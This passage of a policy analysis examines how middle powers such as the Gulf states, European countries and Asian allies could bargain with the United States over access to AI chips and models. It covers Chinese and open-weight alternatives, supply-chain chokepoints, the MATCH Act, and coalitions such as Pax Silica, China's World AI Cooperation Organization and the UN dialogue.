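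Gas sellers, like chip sellers, can often supply another continent if Europeans refuse their price. But Europe can choose among many gas exporters and needs no foreign government's licence to buy, so joint purchasing should be easier for gas than for chips. Even so, if companies only register their demand and remain free not to buy, a seller has little reason to offer the group better terms than it would offer each company alone.

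## What gives a country a better alternative

Buyers of AI chips have fewer alternative suppliers than Europe's gas buyers do. How well a country bargains, alone or in a coalition, depends on what it could get without an American deal and on what the United States would lose without one.

In the earlier example of a deal worth 12, an even split gave 7 to a country that would otherwise have had 2. If a Chinese supplier or a free model raises the country's outside option to 4, the country gets 8. It also gets 8 if it can inflict a loss of 2 on the supplier if talks fail, for instance by withholding a machine that American chip companies need.

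Withholding usually hurts the holder too. If the country would lose 1 by withholding, it gets 7.5, but if it would lose 3, it gets only 6.5, which is less than it would get without the threat. So a threat improves the country's terms only if carrying it out would hurt the other side more than the country. The other side also has to believe the threat, and may not, because once talks have failed the country gains nothing by carrying it out.

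### Chinese chips

Huawei's Ascend chips are the best-known alternative to Nvidia's, but China does not seem to have enough good chips for itself. Chinese companies still seek American chips even though Beijing encourages them to buy domestic ones. A Gulf state that ordered from Huawei would have to compete with those companies for Huawei's chips. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, attributes China's constraints largely to American export controls.

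Even if Huawei could supply enough chips, a buyer could not switch quickly, because it would have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips. Switching would also put its American supplies at risk. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could breach US export rules, so a government can't easily use both companies' chips on the same campus.

The option to buy from China may still influence Washington if American officials expect Chinese supply to grow. The Stanford FSI memo *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes the period in which the United States can shape the spread of AI as short and probably shrinking. If so, Washington has a reason to sign up customers now. A buyer that waits loses computing time, but its Chinese alternative may improve every year.

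### Open-weight models

Anyone with enough chips can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap also depends on the task. In October the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity.

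Open-weight models are the quickest and cheapest alternative to use. A ministry can download one in a day, and nobody can withdraw the copy once it is on the ministry's servers. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, the competition economist Caffarra (2026) points out that both Europeans and Americans have begun to adopt these models widely.

Open-weight Chinese models help a country much more in negotiations over models than over chips. They run on the same processors as closed models, so a government that builds its public services around one will need more chips and may be more eager to sign a chip deal. The alternative would also get worse if Chinese developers stopped publishing new weights, because the country's existing copies would soon be out of date. Some customers will not want Chinese systems at any price. The Brookings analysis *Middle power AI agency*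 (2026) suggests that regulators and insurers may refuse a Chinese controller in a power grid or a hospital.

### Chokepoints

A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain controlled by a few firms or countries that others cannot quickly replace. Three of the most important for AI chips are in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. The timings below are rough judgements.

| Chokepoint | Who controls it | When the US would feel a refusal | Cost to the holder | Could the US replace it? |
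|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips | ASML, Netherlands | Within months if ASML stopped servicing machines; later if it only stopped selling new ones | Sales to its main customers; possible loss of American parts | Not for many years |
| Making the leading AI chips | TSMC, Taiwan | Within weeks or months | Most of TSMC's revenue; Taiwan also relies on American military support | Partly, over several years, from factories in the US |
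| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | Mainly SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea | Within months, as stocks ran out | Sales to their best customers; South Korea also relies on American military support | Partly, if the American firm Micron expanded |

All three could seriously damage the United States, but using them would also badly hurt the countries that hold them. Taiwan could hardly cut off American companies and still count on American protection. A cutoff would also reduce the world's supply of AI chips, including those the threatening country wanted to buy.

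Brookings therefore advises governments not to use these positions to apply pressure. It expects Washington to react even to careful cooperation among its allies, perhaps by attaching licence conditions to chips, tightening cloud contract terms or using security relationships to discourage countries from taking part. Washington could also invoke Section 232, which allows the president to restrict imports on national-security grounds.

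A chokepoint can protect the country that holds it without an explicit threat. American officials know what they would lose in a serious dispute with the Netherlands or South Korea, which gives them a reason for restraint that they don't have with a country that supplies nothing critical.

China controls chokepoints in raw materials, magnets and batteries, which Rhodium Group sees as a threat to the supply chains for robots and other intelligent devices. This could help American allies that can supply the same goods, because the United States also needs alternatives to Chinese supplies.

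### Capital, energy and sites

A government can withhold investment almost immediately, and it loses little if the money can earn a similar return elsewhere. But the United States can find other investors. The UAE's investment framework is worth $140 billion a year, only part of it for AI. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) expected America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion in 2026 alone. Losing the Emirati money would probably slow some projects without stopping the industry.

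Sites with enough electricity are harder to find. A host that refuses a data centre gives up rent, taxes and some jobs, which is usually a modest loss. But large data centres take years to plan and build, so the refusal affects only future capacity, and the developer can look for another country. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, suggests in *The Moonshot* that Australia, Canada and Norway could be attractive hosts. The Gulf states also want to host data centres.

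A host country has more power over a data centre once it is running, because it could cut off the electricity or seize the chips. It could probably do so only once, since chips become outdated within a few years and no American company would send replacements.

### How suppliers limit the alternatives

Washington can also gain by making the buyers' alternatives worse. It needs Dutch and Japanese controls on chip-making machines to limit Chinese chip production. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine to China. Since September 2023 it has also required licences for the more advanced immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use an older technology than EUV. Japan has required licences for 23 kinds of chip-making equipment since July 2023.

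Suppliers most need to coordinate when their machines can replace one another. A chip factory needs lithography machines as well as machines that deposit and etch thin layers of material, so a country that controls the entire supply of machines for one of these steps can block advanced production by itself. But American and Japanese companies sell similar etching machines. If only the United States bans exports of them to China, a Chinese factory can buy from Japan, so American companies lose sales and the factory still gets its machines.

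A similar complaint motivates the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware). In a statement published by Senate Democrats, the sponsors of the Senate version object that American restrictions are stricter than those of close allies and put American companies last. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names ASML and the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon as the bill's main foreign targets.

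The bill would press the Dutch and Japanese governments to align their rules with American ones. If they refused, Washington could apply its own controls to their companies' machines, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). ASML would lose sales of immersion DUV machines to China and could no longer service or supply parts for those already there. The servicing ban might matter more in the short run, because it would affect existing production as well as expansion.

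IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in ASML sales is at risk. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA could also lose a lot of business. They earned a combined $19 billion in China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, though the bill might not end all of it.

The Dutch government opposes the bill because it wants each country to decide its own export controls, and members of the Dutch parliament have backed the government's position. ASML argues that a ban would speed up China's development of its own machines. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible because Chinese toolmakers would gain customers who had no other supplier.

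The executive branch has written the chip-equipment controls since 2022 and can relax them when it likes. The MATCH Act would put a ban on DUV machines and restrictions on five named companies into law, so loosening them would take another act of Congress. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the result as almost immutable. Allies would have more reason to believe the American threat, but a president could no longer offer to lift these controls in return for concessions from Beijing or The Hague.

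Congress has not passed the MATCH Act. AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) records that the House version appeared on 2 April and cleared the Foreign Affairs Committee on 22 April, with 19 Republican and nine Democratic co-sponsors. In November, supporters still planned to attach it to the annual defence bill, but on 8 December IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported a possible delay. If the bill has not passed when a new Congress begins in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

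The ban would affect the Gulf states indirectly. If it kept Chinese chip production low, Huawei, Nvidia's main rival, would have fewer chips to export and would remain weak. If ASML is right, Huawei might eventually become stronger than it would have without the ban.

### The case for acting together

AI policy writers often call countries such as Japan, South Korea, Britain and the larger European states "middle powers" because they have substantial economies but cannot match the United States or China in AI. Brookings argues that they could preserve a real choice between the two by combining their strengths. Under this approach, which Brookings calls "modular sovereignty", they would share what needs scale, such as large training runs and data centres, and leave most applications to national companies.

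It recommends concentrating on factories, hospitals, power grids and other places where American platforms are not yet entrenched and customers care about who controls the system. The first joint project could build on Noetra, a Japanese effort to develop models for robots, in which 44 companies and organisations have invested.

Money is a serious obstacle. Brookings thinks the plan would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds could provide tens of billions. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", large AI data centres, with up to €10 billion of public money. Brookings also suggests using government purchasing. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year, and half of one per cent of that would equal the €10 billion. Firm orders would give companies revenue to borrow against,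 much as launch orders did for the aircraft maker Airbus.

Whether these countries should also negotiate together depends on what they are negotiating over. Dutch lithography and Korean memory are complements, because the American chip industry needs both. Horn and Wolinsky's result implies that each country therefore has more leverage on its own. As customers for Nvidia's chips, the countries are closer to substitutes, because Nvidia can sell to one what another refuses, and that favours joint buying. Japanese robots and Korean memory may also work well together in a product, which is a reason for the two countries to develop the product jointly but not a reason to negotiate jointly with Washington.

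But Horn and Wolinsky's model leaves out retaliation. A government that used its chokepoint alone would also face the tariffs and licence conditions alone, whereas Washington might find a large group harder to punish. In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj proposes that middle powers pool their chokepoints to negotiate access to the best models. If the coalition broke down, its members would at least have spent less finding that out than if they had tried to build a frontier model together.

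The harder problem may be getting the right countries to join. The Netherlands and South Korea already have something that Washington needs, so they would be risking that leverage partly for members that have nothing similar. Countries without a chokepoint would be keen to join but could add little to the threat.

Under Brookings' own proposal, members could make separate deals with American or Chinese companies, so it is not a buyers' coalition in the strict sense. Members would receive shared computing power and access to each other's public contracts only while they contributed, which would give them a reason to stay. But they would still depend on American chips. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, and Brookings acknowledges that this leaves the project exposed to US jurisdiction.

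### Britain as convener

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do it. Britain has some relevant expertise. Its AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026, and the minister responsible, Liz Kendall, said many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*.

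Few middle powers could quickly build a testing institute as good as Britain's, so British testing complements what they have. The United States has its own testers and could replace British testing more easily. A convener might help more by getting governments to tell each other what Washington has offered them, since secrecy makes it easier to play buyers off against one another.

Britain seems unlikely to organise a joint refusal, though. Kendall said that work with other countries should not be seen as weakening Britain's relationship with the United States, home to the five companies that control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

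Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) has a different goal. It proposes using Britain's G20 presidency to secure global safeguards against losing control of AI. That would require American and Chinese support. A group that needs the supplier's agreement cannot also bargain against the supplier, so Britain would probably have to seek these safeguards and bargain over access in separate forums.

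### Leverage through integration

Leicht would rather tie allied industries to American AI companies. In *Forging a Pax Silica*, he proposes that allies keep doing what they are good at, such as making industrial components, and receive access to the most capable AI in return. He thinks Germans would accept this much more readily than an attempt to build a national AI model.

Leicht's later essay *Alliance Engine* proposes that allies gain leverage through joint ventures between American laboratories, which have the best models, and European manufacturers, which have industrial data and expertise (summarised in Caffarra, 2026, *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*). Governments would encourage these ventures and relax the rules on industrial data. Each side would then need the other, so neither could take all the gains. American companies also want to build data centres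 in Europe because they cannot build enough at home, but Leicht does not consider hosting them a strategy in itself.

Caffarra thinks this would make Europe more dependent. The gains go to the side with more bargaining power. That power comes from having alternatives, and a factory that runs on one laboratory's model has few. Even a fair contract would not protect the factory for long, because circumstances change. Caffarra compares the promise with what happened to app developers. App stores needed apps, but there were two big stores and two million apps, so the stores could set the terms.

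Caffarra is in effect arguing that laboratories could substitute one European factory for another. This seems right for companies that do similar work, since a laboratory that has learned from ten car plants would lose little if the eleventh withdrew. The argument is less convincing for a company such as ASML, whose knowledge the laboratory could not get elsewhere.

A country's alternatives also depend on how easily its companies can switch models. Caffarra stresses that open-weight models have narrowed the gap with the best American ones. A manufacturer that designed its systems to work with several models could keep an open-weight one as a fallback, even after integrating an American model. Courts routinely enforce long-term contracts between companies, so Caffarra goes too far in saying that such contracts are almost never enforceable. But a contract would be little help if the US government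 ordered a laboratory to cut off foreign customers, as it did in June 2026.

Caffarra wants Europe to build its own "stack", including both computing infrastructure and models. With today's technology, Europe would have to fill its data centres mostly with American chips. It would have more control over what happened in those data centres but would still need Washington's cooperation to expand.

A more independent option is for a group of allied democracies to build its own frontier models, which Leicht estimates it could do for about $500 billion over four years, according to Reed. That is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the biggest American technology companies are spending in 2026. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht suggests that Europe could contribute money and industry, Britain and Canada researchers, and Japan and South Korea parts of the chip supply chain. But the project would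 need all these contributions, so losing one member could endanger it, and each would have some power to hold up the others.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht nevertheless described integration across the whole alliance as the best outcome. A believable plan for a joint model could help bring that about, because it would improve the allies' alternative even if they never built the model.

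### Carnegie's four scenarios

Much of this disagreement is about how AI will develop. Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, argue that the best strategy depends on the speed of progress and on the "frontier premium", meaning how far the strongest models are ahead of cheaper alternatives such as open-weight ones. They combine these into four scenarios:

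| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

When open-weight models are nearly as capable as American ones, a country that loses access to the American models can switch and lose little. It still has to negotiate for chips, but beyond that it gains most by using AI well. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete at this and even lead.

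In the Chokepoint World, one company or a few develop systems that others cannot easily copy, and the United States restricts who may use the best of them. Open-weight models are then a poor alternative. Winter-Levy and colleagues suggest that the best option for some middle powers may be to hold a position in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off. Countries that each control a different essential input could use this leverage alone. Those that can offer only sites and electricity would need a coalition more, because Washington could replace any one of them.

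It is hard to tell which scenario is closest to the present. The importance of Kimi's three-month lag depends on the speed of progress. If the best models improve by 2 points a month on some scale, a model three months behind is 6 points worse. If progress becomes three times as fast, the same lag means a difference of 18 points. The gap is already longer in cybersecurity, where Washington has the strongest reasons to restrict access.

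Winter-Levy and colleagues conclude that leverage at a chokepoint would be valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable where AI poses the greatest risks to middle powers. Few countries can gain it in time for their next negotiation. Taiwan, one of their examples of a successful bet, began investing in semiconductors in the early 1980s. Brookings suggests keeping a reserve of chips and making it easy to move work between providers. These measures would take much less time, although a reserve only delays the effect of a cut-off.

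## What the existing AI coalitions negotiate

Governments have formed several international groupings on AI since late 2025. The United States leads Pax Silica, which covers supply chains for chips and other AI inputs, and China leads a new organisation in Shanghai. Each has attracted more than two dozen countries. So far their members have mostly declared shared aims, and governments still negotiate individually with Washington over chips.

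A grouping can have one of three structures:

- In a *hub*, one powerful member deals with each of the others separately. They may all sign the same text, but what each one gets depends on its own talks with the leader.
- A *club* gives every member some benefit by rule and withholds it from outsiders, as the EU does with its single market.
- A *coalition* negotiates as one, as EU governments did for COVID-19 vaccines.

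The leader of a hub can still play members off against each other. A club prevents this for the benefits it covers, because everyone who meets the conditions gets them. But club members have no agreement to refuse bad terms together, and a coalition's strength comes from such an agreement.

### How Pax Silica grew

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025, when the first governments signed a short declaration in Washington. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, counts seven founders and 25 signatories by August 2026. IANS's *Paraguay joins US-led AI infrastructure pact* (2026) reports a 26th signatory in October.

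| Date | Signatories | Who joined |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7 | United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea |
| By mid-June 2026 | 14 | Finland, India, Norway, the Philippines, Qatar, Sweden, UAE |
| 25–26 June 2026 | 24 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama |
| August 2026 | 25 | One more |
| 23 October 2026 | 26 | Paraguay |

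The United States seems to have picked the early members of Pax Silica for what they could supply, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. Japan and South Korea make semiconductors, Australia has minerals, India has engineers, and the UAE and Qatar have energy and capital. At least three members have committed money from their sovereign wealth funds. Paraguay offers minerals and hydroelectric power. Taiwan has not signed the declaration but has endorsed its principles in a separate statement.

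Because members contribute such different things, they have more reason to bargain together as buyers of chips than as suppliers. But they would have to organise this outside Pax Silica, which the United States runs.

The EU's signature shows how little Pax Silica resembles a buyers' coalition. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the step as a source of business opportunities and a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty. Germany, Greece and the Netherlands also signed for themselves at the same summit, whereas the EU bought vaccines jointly. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that a fragmented Europe is easier for Washington to manage, and that the lack of a cohesive semiconductor policy weakens Europe's bargaining power. The separate signatures fit that argument, but they probably did Europe little harm, because the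 declaration gave the signatories almost nothing to negotiate over.

### What the signatories promised

NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints the full declaration, which is about a page long. The declaration's main verbs are "affirm", "recognize", "encourage", "seek" and "intend". The signatories want to reduce dependence on unreliable suppliers, coordinate how they enforce controls on sensitive technology, and build data centres and networks that no "countries or entities of concern" control. They do not set deadlines or agree on how to settle disputes.

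The closest the declaration comes to promising chips is an undertaking to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. The text does not define a trusted partner or mention a quantity, and it gives a member no recourse if the US government refuses a licence. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the declaration as non-binding.

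The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called Pax Silica a reversal of the AI Diffusion Rule, because it aims to provide access and has no licensing requirements attached "yet". That is accurate about Pax Silica itself, but membership does not lift the licence requirements in BIS's regulations.

Singapore is a founding signatory of Pax Silica, but this did not exempt it from new US controls on chip exports. On 15 November 2026, it signed a second Pax Silica declaration on protecting sensitive technology. Four days later, BIS's new licence requirement for chip exports to Singapore took effect. Diversion is a risk in both camps, and Indonesia, a founding member of China's rival organisation, came under the same requirement on the same day.

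Membership made no difference to model access in June 2026 either. Two weeks before the Pax Silica summit, the Commerce Department forced the American developer Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its latest models. Asked about this for The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, a State Department representative replied that protecting critical technologies was compatible with American dominance in technology, and that the coalition rested on that understanding.

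### What membership brings

The State Department offers signatories a "concierge" service to help them buy American AI products. The service could speed up purchases by connecting governments with the right sellers and officials, but it can't guarantee a chip licence, because the Commerce Department issues those.

The Atlantic Council also points out a gap in the related American AI Export Program, through which groups of companies sell complete packages of AI technology abroad. Members can get help as customers, but non-American firms appear to be ineligible to join these groups. Some companies had asked Washington to admit trusted foreign suppliers. In February 2026 a White House official announced a "National Champions Initiative" to include partner countries' companies, but the Commerce Department did not mention it in its guidance the following month.

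The other benefits are small or uncertain. In March the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no records showing how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent. The fund is not for buying chips, and even the full $250 million would buy only about 8,300 AI chips at around $30,000 each.

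A project called Pax Pass is closer to a club benefit, giving members that ship AI-related goods through Panama pre-approved, faster customs processing. It would use digital cargo verification and automated risk assessment. According to Tanner and colleagues, the programme could expand to other members' ports if the Panama pilot succeeds. The department described a commitment of up to $50 million, but the public listing showed total programme funding of zero. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had received an award. Gulf buyers would gain little from the pilot because chips sent from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi do not pass through Panama.

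Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, has also cited a manufacturing curriculum developed with Stanford University and an economic security zone in the Philippines, according to IANS's *AI security* (2026). The zone shows that participation can provoke political opposition. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of Filipinos have protested against a proposed hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

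### The AI Opportunity Statement

At the June 2026 summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a separate text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published in full. The statement is open to countries that have not joined Pax Silica. Its signatories "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment that fosters AI innovation" and support policies that promote investment. They also intend to work together to "expand access to AI compute" and to explore joint exports of their AI technology.

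MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises this as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Helberg similarly told the summit that governments should approach AI mainly through "the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction. The text is weaker than either description, because the signatories do not name any regulation to repeal or avoid, and they want the systems they deploy to be "secure and trusted". A government that requires safety tests could reasonably argue that the tests help companies adopt AI with confidence.

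The statement amounts to an exchange of vague promises, lighter regulation for more computing power, which neither side can enforce.

Much of the June statement's wording came from a bilateral agreement. When India joined Pax Silica in February 2026, it signed a statement with the United States as a "bilateral addendum" to the declaration, according to Lokmat Times. The two governments aimed to champion the same "pro-growth regulatory environment", in language nearly identical to the June statement's. Washington then offered a version of that text to other countries. Bahrain's national security adviser, in nasser.bh's *Signing of the Joint Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Partnership* (2026), even presents the June statement as an agreement between Bahrain and the United States, signed by their representatives in his presence.

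Israel also has its own AI partnership with Washington, which the *Joint Statement of the United States and Israel* (Jewish Virtual Library, 2026) calls a "cornerstone" of Pax Silica. Side agreements like this are typical of a hub-and-spoke coalition, because a member that wants something specific asks Washington directly.

### The draft letter about choosing sides

In August 2026, Reuters obtained a draft American letter to the signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the letter as a warning that signatories could not belong to both the American initiative and China's rival framework. The draft never mentions China by name. It states that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and describes signing the Pax Silica declaration as a commitment, more than a subscription.

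Kazakhstan had prompted the letter. The country joined Pax Silica in June, and the State Department celebrated it as the first Central Asian member. In July it became a founding member of China's organisation. Kazakhstan has large reserves of minerals needed for advanced chips, so American officials had reason to worry about which side it would take in a supply dispute.

The draft letter was undated, and in mid-August Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it or whether officials would change it first. The State Department refused to comment. The letter is therefore better evidence of what some American officials wanted than of what Washington has demanded.

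Sending the draft would change the terms of membership considerably. Until then a government could join both groupings while giving up almost nothing, and Kazakhstan's decision to do so was sensible. The draft would require exclusivity but, unlike the supplier's contracts in the earlier example, offers no chips, money or licence in return. A country might still comply for fear of losing goodwill at BIS, and that fear would be stronger among states that need licences than among those that can buy chips freely.

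Members' light obligations also explain why Pax Silica grew so quickly. If members give up nothing, even a tiny benefit keeps them in, and outsiders have little reason to stay out. As with Barrett's environmental treaties, a long list of signatories does not show that the coalition could hold together if it required members to give up something significant.

### The San Francisco Declaration

Ten Pax Silica members (the seven founders, India, Qatar and the UAE) took a further step at a retreat in San Francisco on 15 November 2026. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands, where ASML is based, were not among them.

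The ten countries agreed on two categories they want to protect, according to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). Sensitive technologies include materials, software, components and manufacturing knowledge whose theft could give a hostile state a military, intelligence or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks, communications systems and the digital platforms that coordinate them.

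They also proposed five working groups:

- policies that favour innovation;
- adoption of advanced AI in important sectors;
- cooperation along the supply chain;
- "safe harbours" and security hubs for supply chains;
- security and resilience.

None of the five groups is responsible for allocating chips or setting common licence terms. The group on security and resilience could come closest, because countries that agree on how to protect chips would have a stronger case for easier access to them.

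The State Department said the declaration turned shared principles into "a working partnership with a common baseline". A common definition of sensitive technology is useful because governments can't coordinate controls if they disagree about what to control. But the declaration creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty-like obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Each government will decide later what to do.

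Beijing objects that the group is exclusive. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in a Chinese state newspaper, calls it an "exclusive small circle" that would raise costs and deprive its members' companies of markets. Some of those costs are real, such as ASML's potential losses in China. The description fits coordinated export controls better than it fits the declaration, which does not yet exclude anyone.

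### What China's organisation and the United Nations offer

China's alternative has a more formal structure. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty. The members include Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

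Members get a say in a permanent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Xinhua reports that it aims to promote cooperation and global governance, and to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua reports no allocation of chips or computing power, nor any requirement to buy Chinese technology. At a conference in Shanghai the same month, China's economic planning agency published an action plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including computing and open ecosystems, but this is a national plan and gives the organisation's members no rights.

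A founding seat may still appeal to a country such as Laos, which is unlikely to get much attention from the United States. Joining requires little, and China might later favour members when it has more chips to export. China can also cite the member governments as supporters of its approach to AI governance.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all 193 member states, as well as companies, academics and civil society groups. Participants at its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, discussed AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights and oversight. The UN had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only type of participant to rank capacity-building first, while most others ranked safety first.

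That ranking shows strong demand for help with access. A UN scientific panel reported that the United States has about 75 per cent, and China about 15 per cent, of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for guaranteed access for developing countries. But the Dialogue has no chips to distribute and cannot make anyone else supply them. Members, in return, have to do little more than attend. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

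Washington sent a White House adviser to Geneva instead of a senior official. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) combined a "rejection of global governance" with an offer to equip allies with American technology. The Geneva forum is unlikely to settle who gets chips because the United States, the main potential supplier, rejects it, but it could help poorer governments find others with the same needs.

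Other governments have issued declarations on safety without bargaining over access. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, November 2026) affirms its signatories' common responsibility for safe and widely available AI.

The G7 came closer to negotiating. At their June summit in France, the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The six members other than the United States could use such talks to demand the same terms for all of them, though discussing a scheme together is still far from agreeing to refuse separate offers.

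### Hub, club or coalition?

None of these groupings is a coalition that negotiates as one, though the classification is debatable in each case.

| Grouping | Closest structure | Best objection |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica, including the San Francisco group | Hub | Members are starting to develop common definitions and shared projects |
| AI Opportunity Statement | Hub, with one text for all | All signatories accept the same wording, as they would under a common rule |
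| World AI Cooperation Organization | Club in form, without a known material benefit | China's dominance may make it a hub in practice |
| UN Global Dialogue | None of the three | Developing countries could use it to form a coalition |
| G7 talks on "trusted partners" | Undecided | Washington may end up approving each partner separately |

The objection about Pax Silica is the most important, because Washington controls something that members badly want. Helberg describes the initiative as flexible and a "two-way street". Flexibility helps it attract members with different interests, but they can't rely on a benefit that Washington may adjust for each country. Even so, organisations often begin with vague declarations and acquire real functions later, and Pax Silica was less than a year old when the San Francisco group proposed its working groups.

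The Atlantic Council recommends that Pax Silica create a fund to build refineries in the countries that mine the minerals, an agreement to let skilled workers move between members, and shared standards that would make AI products easier to sell across the group. These common benefits would make Pax Silica more of a club, but none would guarantee its members chips.

The UAE has proposed a Pax Silica platform that can verify where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. BIS could then waive the individual licence requirement for any member that joined the platform and met its standard. The IEC licence exception for countries with matching export controls is a precedent. The exemption would give buyers a reason to accept monitoring, and a member could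 not get it merely by promising a larger investment.

Washington would have to give up some leverage to do this. It can now ask Qatar for one thing and Saudi Arabia for another, and a common exemption would leave it much less to trade. Officials who want foreign investment in American data centres, which was an aim of the March 2026 draft rule, would probably resist. They might accept a club that offered benefits such as faster customs clearance but not access to chips.

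Singapore would be a good test of whether Pax Silica can become a club for chip access. It has signed both Pax Silica declarations but is still subject to the November licence requirement. If BIS removed that requirement because Singapore had met a standard open to every member, Pax Silica would have become such a club. A separate US–Singapore deal could get Singapore the same number of chips, but the other members would still have to negotiate their own deals.

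## How access to models is granted and withdrawn

Pax Silica's members have even less assurance of access to AI models than to chips. A government that has received its chips can keep using them whatever Washington decides next, although it may not get replacements. The weights of an American model usually stay on servers that the developer controls, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can therefore end the service within a day, as the US government made Anthropic do in June 2026.

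Nvidia's part in a chip deal is largely over once it has delivered the chips, but a model developer has to keep supplying the service. The developer is also a third party to any understanding between governments, so it can decline to sell access that Washington has promised an ally. Washington can also forbid the developer from providing access it has promised.

Models are less scarce than chips. Serving one more country takes some computing power but doesn't require training another model, so one country's access takes little away from the others. The main danger to others is that a user might misuse or leak a powerful model.

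### What Anthropic had offered abroad

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders repair important software before attackers had similar tools. On 2 June the company extended it to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A Financial Times report, summarised in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, listed Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea among those countries.

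Winter-Levy and colleagues describe this as access for governments and institutions, but Anthropic promised less in its announcement. The announcement covered organisations, many of them infrastructure operators and software vendors, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic did not commit to a minimum period of access.

Anthropic made a separate offer to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would join Glasswing. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides still had to agree on how to make the access secure. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported that they were also discussing how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems.

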